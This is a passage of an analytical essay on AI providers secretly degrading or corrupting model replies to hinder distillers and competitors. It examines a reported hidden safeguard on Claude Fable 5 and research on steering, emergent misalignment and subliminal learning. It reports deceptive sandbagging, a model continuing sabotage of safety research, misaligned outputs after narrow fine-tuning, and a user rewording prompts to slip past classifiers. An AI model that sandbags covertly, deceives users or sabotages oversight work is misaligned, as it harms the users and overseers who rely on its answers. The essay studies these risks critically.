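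Real figures are scarce. Anthropic's current two-stage classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, according to Xu Chao. But it detects attempts to extract hidden reasoning, such as a request to translate earlier reasoning into another language. Distillers who ask ordinary questions are harder to recognise, so the error rate in detecting them would probably be higher. The distillers' share of traffic is not public and could be well above 0.05 per cent, since Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of their paid traffic.

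Selective alteration still produces far fewer wrong answers than altering every reply. In the example, it would add 1,000 wrong answers per million requests even if every altered reply were wrong, while antidistillation sampling applied to every reply would add 50,000. But many of those 1,000 may go to the same people. Suppose half of the wrong flags fall on the 1 per cent of legitimate requests that most resemble distillation. The overall rate of wrong flags is still 0.1 per cent, but for that group it is 5 per cent. A provider that flags whole accounts has more evidence for each decision, but a single mistake then affects all of a customer's requests.

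### Why hidden errors stay uncorrected

A customer who gets a refusal knows when it happened and which request caused it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) had asked Claude about debugging and was told that the question raised cybersecurity concerns. The commenter explained this in a new conversation and got help. Other users complain publicly, as some did about requests wrongly flagged on Claude Fable 5, which Understanding AI discusses in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic says it is working to reduce these errors.

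A secretly corrupted answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Suppose the model is normally wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the classifier in the example turns another 0.1 per cent of a customer's replies into wrong ones. When that customer finds a wrong answer, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the provider caused it deliberately. The customer would be sensible to blame the model or the wording of the question, and has no reason to complain. Without complaints, the provider loses information too, and has to find its own mistakes by examining flagged traffic. The LessWrong post argues that users' complaints helped Anthropic make earlier safeguards more precise.

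Another commenter on the post was using Claude to check the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when it displayed a notice that it had switched to a weaker model. The work was still good, and the commenter would not have spotted the change without the notice. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that even an expert can miss a moderate loss of quality.

Hidden safeguards may affect fewer people than visible ones. Explaining why it had briefly and secretly limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models, Anthropic said that a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and very few wrong flags, whereas a visible one has to withstand probing (quoted in Willison, 2026). WinBuzzer (2026) likewise warned that visible safeguards might create more false positives while the classifiers improved. A provider may therefore have to choose between many visible mistakes and a few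 hidden ones. Visible mistakes usually waste a customer's time and cause annoyance, but a hidden one can leave the customer with a false belief. Nobody has measured how often that happens or how much harm it does.

### Whose requests look like a distiller's

In its February report, Anthropic listed three signs of a distillation campaign: a large volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training. Evaluators who run benchmarks produce all three. They send thousands of similarly worded questions about one ability, often ask the model to show its working, and may repeat each question to measure how much the answers vary. They also use models to grade other models' answers against a list of criteria, which is one of the tasks Anthropic found in DeepSeek's traffic.

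Academics can be mistaken for distillers because of both their accounts and their prompts. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. A researcher who systematically varies a prompt to see what changes the answer will also look like a distiller trying to capture every aspect of an ability.

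Firms that train their own small models can resemble competitors. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, describes a small travel app that uses its own trained models to represent text as numbers and to order search results. Ready objected to the hidden limits on Fable 5 because a developer who got a poor answer about such a model could not tell whether Claude was confused, the problem had no solution or a restriction had taken effect. Ready does not report an actual case of degraded help. The harm Ready describes is this uncertainty, which can affect far more developers than the classifier flags.

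Customers of resellers share accounts, networks or payment methods with distillers. If a provider corrupts all replies to a proxy service's accounts, everyone using those accounts gets bad answers. Some of these customers are breaking the provider's rules on where it offers access, but others may not know whose model they are using. If Anthropic had identified the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude and corrupted its replies, Moonshot's customers would have received the false answers. The 69 per cent in the example therefore leaves out some innocent people, because it counts everything a distiller sends as the distiller's own request.

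Developers of agents repeatedly send the same long instructions in automated requests, and may edit earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten it. Anthropic accepts that such edits can be legitimate but notes that they are also a common distillation technique. A wrong answer can do more harm in an agent than in a chat, because the agent may run a faulty command or pass a false result to its next step before anyone reads it. If each request had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a corrupted reply, an agent that made 200 requests in one task would have an 18 per cent chance of receiving at least one. In practice, corrupted replies would probably cluster, so fewer tasks would be affected, but each affected task would receive more of them.

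### What happens to measurements

Suppose a model would answer 80 per cent of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly, but the provider secretly corrupts 5 per cent of its replies to the evaluator. If every corrupted reply is wrong, the measured score falls to 76 per cent. Chance usually moves such a score by only one or two points, so the evaluator would reasonably report the errors as a real weakness. A second evaluator whom the classifier did not flag would get 80 per cent, and neither could explain the difference. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's steering method changes the style of corruption from one request to the next, so even one evaluator could get inconsistent results.

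Underestimating a model's abilities is dangerous in safety tests. If the provider has weakened the model's replies, an evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model can't help with a cyberattack, and others then rely on that conclusion when deciding which precautions it needs. Safety researchers also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. According to the LessWrong post, users can't distinguish sandbagging from a provider secretly weakening the model. A researcher who detected the drop in performance could therefore mistake the provider's decision for sandbagging.

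Published scores can also overstate how well a model performs for people who get altered replies. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argues that the public won't necessarily get the scores in Anthropic's announcement, because the safeguards send some prompts to a weaker model. Those fallbacks are visible, so an evaluator can count them and report how often they happen, which isn't possible with hidden alterations.

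A provider could exempt known evaluators from corrupted outputs, which would be the right solution for testing the model's most dangerous capabilities. But exempt evaluators would no longer measure what flagged customers receive. Independent testers who don't identify themselves could still receive corrupted outputs, and distillers would have another reason to pose as researchers.

These distortions follow from how the defences work, but nobody has documented one in a real evaluation. The Fable 5 episode did lead to avoidance. According to the LessWrong post, its author's friends in safety research could not tell whether the hidden limits covered their work and were very hesitant to use the model.

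### People who use the student

A student model trained on corrupted replies eventually has its own users, who may be a rival's paying customers or people who download the model for free. They took no part in the dispute between the provider and the distiller, and they may not know that the model was distilled.

The only evidence of how corrupted outputs affect people who use a student model comes from test scores. When 5 per cent of the replies in *DistillGuard* were wrong, the student's grade for conversation fell by 4.4 per cent and the teacher's by 1.2 per cent. With 30 per cent wrong, the grades fell by 7.0 and 4.6 per cent. This would make conversation worse for the student's users than for the provider's customers. The differences are small, though, and the grader was the model the student started from. No experiment has followed people who used a corrupted student.

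A student model that passes its maker's tests but fails elsewhere may be more dangerous to users than an obviously weak one, which they would abandon for a better model. Providers have an incentive to cause such failures, because distillers would discard any corrupted replies that their quality checks caught. Those checks also protect the student's users, and a provider that learns to evade them removes that protection without knowing whether the student will write advertisements or answer medical questions. So far this is an argument rather than a finding. The errors that are hardest to notice have turned out to harm students least, which limits both the danger and the value of the defence.

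Providers reply that illicit copies are already dangerous. Anthropic argued in February that such copies are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, so abilities useful for biological weapons or cyberattacks could spread without protection, especially if the distiller publishes the weights. In October, it wrote more cautiously in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that companies had released distilled models without proportionally robust safeguards. It named Zhipu, which it says distilled the cyber abilities of leading US models. If corruption made such a model much worse at attacking computer networks, the benefit to the public could outweigh the harm from many poor answers to the model's ordinary users.

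But corruption does not give the student model the safeguards it lacks. A weakened student will still attempt dangerous requests, and it will answer harmless ones less well. Tests of these defences have mostly measured performance in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and conversation, so they don't show whether corruption makes a student less useful to an attacker. The safety argument for corruption is strongest when a provider corrupts only replies about dangerous abilities. Even then, a refusal would keep the same information from the distiller without giving false answers to a security researcher whom the classifier flagged by mistake.

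## Honesty and disclosure when answers are made worse in secret

A provider that secretly corrupts a reply misleads whoever reads it, even if the reply does no other harm. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026, when it set up Claude to give weaker help, without notice, to customers who seemed to be developing frontier models. It then apologised and changed its approach. This is still the clearest public test of how people react when a provider secretly worsens answers to hold back competitors.

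### Two days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, went on general sale. Classifiers checked requests to Fable, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any that seemed to concern a restricted subject such as cybersecurity or biology. In the launch post, which Interconnects quotes, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever the older model answered and said that this did not happen in more than 95 per cent of sessions.

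On the same day, Anthropic published a 319-page system card of test results and safety disclosures, which set out a different rule for requests about developing frontier language models. Fable would answer these itself, but less effectively, and would not notify the user. Anthropic's examples were building pipelines for a model's initial training, linking many computers to train one model, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic could weaken a reply by changing the prompt, by adding steering vectors to the model's activations (the technique that Ngo and Chattopadhyay use against distillers), or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

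Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that by the next day Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June the company rewrote the passage. Under the revised rules in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), flagged requests in Claude's apps go to the latest Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. Developers using the programming interface get a refusal that gives the category of reason, or can choose to have another model answer. Anthropic's product page for the current version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still describes a fallback.

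### Competitors, not distillers

The hidden safeguard was not a defence against distillation, though people often call it one. In the original card, Anthropic listed distillation attempts, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as areas where users would see that it had intervened. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quoted the passage on 10 June when he drew attention to Ready's complaint about it. Axios' launch-day report, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), also included distillation among the requests that Fable handed to Opus 4.8.

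The hidden safeguard applied to customers who wanted help designing and training their own models. They might never have trained anything on Claude's replies. The episode is still relevant to distillation because Anthropic secretly used methods that researchers have proposed against distillers on possible competitors.

Anthropic's safeguard is harder to defend than most of those proposals in that it was meant to hinder the person reading the reply. A defence such as PART, which reorders the reasoning and keeps the answer, is meant to hinder a student model and leave the reader well informed. Anthropic's safeguard was milder, however, in that Anthropic wrote that Claude would still respond helpfully. It also did not propose to give anyone false answers, which is what a provider does when it sends decoys to suspected distillers.

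### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic wanted to limit this kind of help because it feared speeding up other developers whose models might be as risky as its own but have weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited such use, but a contract does little to stop the people most willing to break it, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping them.

Anthropic hid the safeguard so that it could target fewer people. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, explains that when fallbacks are visible, a user can find out where the line is by rewording a blocked request until the fallback stops. To withstand this, a visible classifier has to flag many harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones. One user reported that Fable would help with research on the inner workings of models if he mentioned safety every six words and never wrote "improve".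 Mowshowitz suspects that such stories are mostly jokes, but a determined competitor could actually use this method.

Anthropic did not retract this reasoning when it apologised. It warned that the visible version would wrongly flag more requests until it had improved the classifiers, and gave users ways to report mistakes. The hidden version may therefore have altered fewer honest requests than the visible one now blocks. But Anthropic conceded that customers are owed the information anyway: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Taken literally, that principle also rules out secretly corrupting replies to suspected distillers, a practice the three US agencies recommended to American AI companies three months later.

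### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". He found the visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to them. He asked why it had not added another visible classifier for AI research, and concluded from the different treatment of this one subject that the measure had more to do with protecting Anthropic's market position than with safety. After the reversal, he praised its speed but said it did not fully restore trust.

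Others objected mainly to the restriction. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman quotes both. A visible fallback resolves Lambert's question but not Howard's complaint, because it also hinders rivals. Several days after the reversal, Thompson (2026) argued more broadly in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

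Willison did not want a model that silently corrupted its replies about chip design in order to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. He thinks a company may reasonably stop rivals from using its product to compete with it. He also thinks the hidden safeguard was the option that inconvenienced users least, judged only by the replies they received. He still called it unacceptable, because people who know that a provider secretly alters some replies will doubt the others. If the provider alters 0.03 per cent of replies and customers worry about 3 per cent, they doubt a hundred replies for every one altered. He would prefer a visible fallback, even if it affected ten times as many requests.

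The 3 per cent figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how much doubt the episode caused. But Mowshowitz saw many people claim confidently that the true rate must have been well above 0.03 per cent, and outsiders had no way to check. Testers can count visible fallbacks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reported that 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts fell back to Opus, and that Fable scored 84.3 per cent while the unrestricted Mythos scored 88. A fallback can still seriously reduce quality, but a customer who sees the notice can at least take the problem elsewhere. On the hardest tasks of another programming test, FrontierCode, Fable scored 29.3 per cent and Opus 13.4.

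Secretly weakening answers easily creates doubt because AI services also get worse by accident. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January 2026 the company unintentionally lowered one of the settings that determine how long GPT-5.2 thinks, and restored it on 4 February. Anthropic had faced complaints earlier in the year from developers who said quiet changes to Claude Code had made it worse. A company known to weaken answers deliberately will find it harder to convince customers that a later drop in quality is a mistake.

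Mowshowitz also argued against the critics that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects, such as sex and violence, and that users can't see when this affects a reply. If all hidden limits are wrong, every company that sells a chatbot is at fault. But a limit in the weights applies to all customers, who can discover it and compare results. A provider that uses a classifier can give worse answers only to particular requests or accounts, and the people who get them may have nobody to compare with.

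### Refusing, withholding, giving less and lying

A provider that does not want to help can respond in several morally different ways. For example, a customer might ask how to split a training job across 64 chips connected by a slow network.

The provider can refuse the question, or pass it to a weaker model and say so. The customer then gets less help but isn't misled. The provider can also withhold part of the model's output, for example by giving the correct settings with a labelled summary instead of the full reasoning. It can secretly give a worse answer, such as settings that work but make the customer's job take twice as long as the model's usual recommendation would. Or it can lie, for example by saying that a setting will speed up the job when it will slow it down.

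Lying means asserting something one believes to be false. Deception is broader, because people can also create a false belief using only true statements. Every sentence in a secretly worsened answer may be true, but the customer takes it for the model's best advice, and the provider is relying on that. Secretly giving less is deceptive because customers expect the provider to make the same effort for everyone who pays the same price, unless it tells them otherwise. An ordinary short answer isn't deceptive, because nobody expects a reply to contain everything a model could write.

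Defences against distillation range from withholding information, such as by summarising the model's reasoning, to lying, such as by sending wrong answers or fake tools to flagged accounts. Antidistillation sampling falls between the two because it causes extra wrong answers, which the provider delivers as if they were the model's normal work.

PART is harder to classify as honest or deceptive. Each step in the rewritten trace can be true, but a provider that presents the trace as the model's own reasoning misdescribes how the model reached its answer. This misleads an auditor who wants to know whether the model noticed its own mistake, though not a customer who only wants to check the arithmetic. The provider could correct this by labelling the trace as edited. The label would not help a student model learn from the trace, although the distiller would then know that the trace might need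 rewriting before use.

When a provider rewrites traces, any harm to honest readers is an unwanted side effect, whereas Anthropic's hidden safeguard worked only if the reader got poorer help. The provider's intent may affect how much blame it deserves, but it makes no difference to a customer who has acted on a bad answer.

### Whether a general notice amounts to consent

Anthropic described its hidden safeguard in a public document on the day it took effect. It also kept selling Opus 4.8 on the same terms. A defender could therefore argue that anyone who chose Fable had agreed to the safeguard.

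People sometimes agree to have information withheld from them. In a placebo-controlled drug trial, patients take a pill without knowing whether it contains the drug. They learn this before they start, along with their chances of getting the placebo, and they can leave at any time. An ethics committee has approved the trial, and doctors can find out what a patient took if something goes wrong. Anthropic's notice gave the purpose of its safeguard, the subjects concerned and a rough estimate of how often it would take effect. But it was a passage in a very long document that most customers would never have opened. Someone who got a weakened answer would not have learned of it afterwards, and no independent body had approved the measure. Publishing the policy was better than concealing it, but few of the people affected can be said to have agreed to it.

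A more prominent notice would answer part of this objection. It might even help a provider that corrupts outputs to deter distillers, because a distiller who knows that some replies may be bad has to check all of them. The provider can publish the policy as long as it doesn't reveal which replies it has altered. But honest customers read the same notice. If it is alarming enough to make distillers check everything, it gives customers reason to do the same, and they usually have fewer means of checking.

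The notice would be more useful if the provider also listed what it never alters. Customers who read "We may edit reasoning traces, but we do not change final answers" know what they can rely on. They learn almost nothing from "We may take measures to protect our models," even if both sentences cover the same practice. A provider that sends wrong answers cannot promise to leave final answers unchanged, which is a good reason to treat wrong answers differently from edited traces.

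No notice reaches everyone who reads the replies. A developer who builds an app on Claude accepts Anthropic's terms, but the app's users may never see them. The Moonshot customers whose requests went to Claude could not have consented either, because they didn't know Claude was answering them.

### Deceiving someone who breaks the rules

Distillers who open accounts under false names deceive the provider first, so they seem to have little claim to honesty in return. An accepted practice in computer security rests on this idea: the honeypot, a decoy machine that looks like part of a company's network but holds nothing of value. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so almost everyone it deceives is an intruder. A provider that corrupts replies on its ordinary service has no such assurance, because customers and distillers use the same service.

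Anthropic's safeguard was even less like a honeypot, because its classifier responded to the subject of a request. People who study how to train large models, or who design chips to sell to many laboratories, ask about the subjects that triggered it without building a competitor to Claude. Anthropic justified the measure by citing the people most willing to break its terms, but a classifier can't identify them from a question about chip design.

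Even when the provider is sure that it has found a distiller, it should ask whether an honest measure would be enough. People who defend lying to a would-be murderer about where the victim is hiding usually assume that silence would give the victim away. A provider doesn't face that dilemma, because it can refuse to answer. Secrecy does have real value, since open refusals help a distiller adapt, but the benefit is only that deception saves the provider effort and catches some copying that refusal would miss. Whether that justifies deception depends on how serious the copying is and who else reads the replies. The case for it is strongest when the provider has used payment records or network data to tie an account to fraud and the account forwards nothing to unsuspecting customers, and it is weak when a classifier has flagged the account based on the wording of its prompts.

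Anthropic's strongest defence of secrecy was that it spared honest customers. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags ten times as many honest customers as a hidden one. A customer who didn't know in advance whom the classifier would flag should still choose the visible safeguard if a hidden mistake does more than ten times as much harm as a visible one. It may not for a casual question, but it easily could for the training job on 64 chips, because a customer who is openly refused can switch to another model in minutes, while a poor configuration can waste days of rented computing time.

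### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that if Claude decides to help with a task, it should either do so as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It should not deceptively sandbag, which means giving a worse answer while implying that this is its best. Claude may decline without explaining why, but the constitution rules out the kind of reply that the hidden safeguard in the Fable case was designed to produce.

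The research organisation Forethought points out this conflict in *Notes on Inference Integrity*. A defender of the safeguard could answer that the constitution applies to Claude and not to Anthropic, and that Claude did not choose to sandbag. Anthropic altered the prompt or the activations, and Claude may have done its best under those conditions. This defence is correct about the model but is little help to the customer, who receives the same reply either way and cannot tell which part of the serving stack made it worse.

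Secretly making answers worse also reduces the value of tests done on the model. In its launch post, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference can't account for a safeguard designed to change how the model behaves. In the system card, Anthropic considered the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research inside other AI companies. Mowshowitz noticed that this concern was in tension with Anthropic's own rule making Claude less useful for such research. When Anthropic withdrew the hidden version of the safeguard, it also deleted a footnote in that part of the card about how the safeguards affected the model's alignment. It kept an account of its welfare concerns about the hidden version, including objections from interviews with Mythos 5.

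OpenAI's most relevant rule covers instructions a model can't carry out. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI tells its models to be explicit about any such instruction and then either follow the rest or refuse. It also promises to be more open when it changes its models' behaviour in significant ways, for instance by adding system messages, but only in consumer products such as ChatGPT. It notes that API customers may not be aware of system messages it has inserted. The promise does not cover the API, where a provider worried about distillation would most want to alter replies.

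In the same document, OpenAI openly says that it hides its models' reasoning, except for possible summaries, partly because the reasoning may contain material that breaks its rules and partly for competitive reasons. Customers may dislike this, but they aren't misled. OpenAI has sometimes disclosed less. When it began sending sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations to a different model in September 2025, it said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Disclosure on request helps people who already suspect a change, but secret degradation is designed to keep them from suspecting one.

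OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, adding a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another revision in October, with clearer guidance on human intent and oversight. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. Like Anthropic's constitution, the Spec is mainly addressed to the model, but a provider would mostly corrupt outputs elsewhere in the serving stack.

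Forethought proposes that companies close this gap with a "system spec", which would hold the whole deployed system to the standards they set for the model. Companies could also pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers only under certain conditions. One reason is that a company could also use the methods that deter competitors to make an honest model less honest on a sensitive subject, favour one government or treat a single person differently, and governments might press it to do so. Such a change would be easier to hide than a change in training, because the company could apply it to very few users and withdraw it quickly.

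The proposed pledge forbids only undisclosed interventions. Anthropic had disclosed its safeguard, which would have broken the pledge only because Forethought also requires disclosures to be prominent. A provider could comply by announcing on its pricing page that it sends false answers to suspected distillers. The pledge would also be hard to enforce, since outsiders can seldom detect a change that affects a handful of accounts. Forethought accepts that this protection is rather weak, and relies for now on employees who are willing to report a breach, with outside verification to follow.

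## Effects on the model whose outputs are corrupted

The effect of secretly corrupted replies on the model's own honesty depends on where the provider makes the change. A provider could argue that the deception happens only in its serving stack and that the model stays as honest as before, which is true of some methods but doubtful for others.

| Where the provider makes the change | Examples | When the model encounters it |
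|---|---|---|
| After the model, in the finished reply | PART, trace rewriting, TARS | Only if the altered text returns later in the conversation |
| After the model, in the sampler | Antidistillation sampling, PoE | From the next token onwards |
| In the model's input | Fake tools, added instructions | Before it writes anything |
| In its activations | Stylistic corruption | While it writes |
| In its weights | DOGe, nasty teachers | In every reply |

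Only changing the weights alters the model itself. A provider can switch the other methods off and have the same model as before, unless it has since trained the model on altered replies. Changing the sampler is a borderline case because the sampler acts after the model has computed its probabilities, but the model then often has to continue from a word to which it assigned a low probability.

### What a model can detect while it writes

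*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested a deliberately crude form of altered sampling. Nineteen open models answered simple factual questions, and the software replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word before they produced the next token. Between 62 and 97 per cent of the replies, depending on the model, became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the substitute word. Some models recovered, including a Gemma model that was asked for the capital of Australia with "canoe" as the substitute. It wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra.

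In the eight tokens after each swap, every model's words were less probable than in an undisturbed answer, typically by between 6 and 42 per cent. The models remarked on the out-of-place word in 1 to 46 per cent of replies, depending on the model, but stated that a word had been swapped in fewer than one in a thousand. When they commented, they usually gave a false explanation, such as a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

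Antidistillation sampling distorts outputs much less at mild settings, because it mostly favours words that were already plausible under the teacher model. Even so, if a customer asks about a strange word in a reply, the model may apologise for a mistake that the sampler introduced. A sampler can therefore cause an honest model to make false statements about itself, even though nobody trained it to.

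A change to the prompt is the easiest for a model to detect, since it can read the prompt. It may not detect that a listed tool is fake, in which case the provider deceives both the model and the distiller. But if the prompt tells the model to give a wrong answer, the model takes part in the deception. When Anthropic audits its models, it treats compliance with instructions to deceive a user as a fault. A provider that relied on such instructions would have to train its model to obey them only when they come from the provider, and the model might not distinguish the provider's instructions from other people's.

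Steering is harder for a model to detect. Researchers study this by injecting a concept's vector and asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. According to *Steering Awareness* (2025), production Claude models detected such vectors unreliably. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an open model with 32 billion parameters answered "yes" with a probability of 0.2 per cent when no concept was injected and 0.3 per cent when one was. Training can improve detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which lightly retrained models detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms.

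Detecting a disturbance is also easier than identifying its cause. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), models asked to choose between altered input, altered activations and no change could not reliably distinguish the first two. If a provider has changed the weights, the model presumably has even less evidence to work with, because the change is present in every computation.

### When altered text returns in a long task

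Many agents resend the whole conversation to the model at each step. If an agent takes 200 steps and the provider corrupts the tenth reply, the model rereads that reply at each of the remaining 190 steps, unless the agent shortens its history.

Models process their own text differently from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured this by the entropy of a model's next-token predictions, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens. Entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. When five large models answered the same 20 prompts and read one another's answers, each was most certain of the next token when reading its own answer. The difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Part of the difference came from an internal signal that tracks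 how unlikely each incoming token is. A trace rewritten by a second model would therefore probably register as unfamiliar to the teacher and make it less certain of how to continue.

Models can sometimes report such changes. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, had models choose between pairs such as independent and blockbuster games, then inserted text in the model's voice that argued for the option it normally rejects. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written everything attributed to it, it detected 9 to 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on where they were. It never disowned text it had written. Under the strongest questioning, it detected 95 per cent of the changes to its reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that other models mostly did little better than chance, and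 often did worse. A few sentences missing from a TARS trace would be much less noticeable to a model than an argument against its own preferences.

A corrupted reply can make later replies in the same conversation worse, even if the provider leaves those alone, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more errors when its history already contains some. Telling the model to check its work did not fully solve this. Showing it only the most recent turns helped, but that suits only tasks in which the older turns don't matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), summarising this line of research, reports that larger models are affected too, but that the effect disappears when a model reasons before it answers. The danger is therefore greatest for customers who turn reasoning off to save money.

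A model may also continue misconduct that appears in its history. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 records in which it appeared to have started sabotaging safety research. Anthropic reports that the model actively continued the sabotage in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for three earlier Claude models. Most defences against distillation insert errors or odd phrasing, which is less worrying. But if a provider planted decoys that showed the model lying to a user, the model would have a bad example to follow each time it was given that conversation again.

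The provider can avoid some of these effects by storing the uncorrupted reply and restoring it before the model rereads the conversation. That should work for reasoning, which customers seldom answer directly. It works badly for a wrong answer, because the customer's next message responds to the false version and would make no sense after the true one. It would also be hard to match the stored text to the conversation when developers edit their agents' histories.

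### Training that spreads beyond its subject

The evidence on changed weights comes mainly from two lines of research, neither of which tested a defence against distillation. One concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model's replies to questions unrelated to programming then included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money, and calls for the eradication of humanity. Other researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice, with reinforcement learning in which models learned to cheat, and even with data that looked harmless.

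Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets that cause the effect. They then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, dangerous advice and sycophancy, with 3,202 test items, and left out those on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They measured each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become:

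$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of replies that show the misbehaviour. If $r$ rises from 10 to 28 per cent, $\Delta$ is 0.2. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size, and were near zero for the control models. Ministral also lost almost seven points of general ability, so part of its result may reflect confusion. Deception increased in every model, though only by 0.005 in the Qwen model, whose unusual architecture may have limited the effect of the training method.

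One of the 13 datasets, made up of misaligned answers about mathematics, is fairly close to what a provider might use against distillers. Models trained on it gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues originally asked, but their deception result rose by an average of 0.31. That means a rise of 9 to 17 percentage points, because the models already gave deceptive replies to between 46 and 70 per cent of the deception questions before training.

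There are reasons to expect a similar effect from DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer so that its reasoning misleads a student. Small changes can be enough, since researchers have produced emergent misalignment with the smallest possible add-on to a model's weights. One of several competing explanations is that a model picks up the intent implied by its training data, and training a model to mislead its readers implies bad intent.

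Other features of DOGe count against a similar effect. Its sample solutions are the teacher's own normal replies, its objective doesn't mention harm, and only the last layer changes. Emergent misalignment is also less stable than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the apparent, almost immediate recovery after a few good examples depended largely on the length of the training replies. With replies of equal length, the models repeatedly misbehaved and recovered.

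Fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers to suspected distillers would resemble these experiments much more closely than DOGe does. The side effects would also be harder to detect. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hide it until a particular context brings it out. In a model that misleads only flagged users, the flag is such a context, so the provider would have to test the model's general behaviour with the flag on as well as off.

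### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The second line of research concerns subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. For example, researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest, without mentioning cats. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

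The effect can be strong but is easily lost. In one test, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, and the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. The share was only 12.9 per cent when they tested the student without the standard system prompt used in training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of LoRA adapters, the small add-ons that most such experiments use. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not check how those models had been trained.

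The main risk to a provider may be to its own later models. Anthropic says the training data for Mythos 5 included synthetic text from other models, though it does not say which ones. If a later model were trained on replies from a corrupted teacher, it might pick up some of the teacher's altered tendencies. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, which is more likely for a provider's own models than for a rival's. It can also occur between different models when the training prompts cover many subjects.

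Hadley and Gultepe (2026) showed in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a teacher biased by steering vectors, without retraining, also produces data that pass on the bias. But all these experiments used simple preferences or similar traits, and it is uncertain whether a tendency to write poor reasoning would spread in the same way. In any case, a provider can easily label every altered reply and keep it out of its training data.

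### What Anthropic saw in Claude

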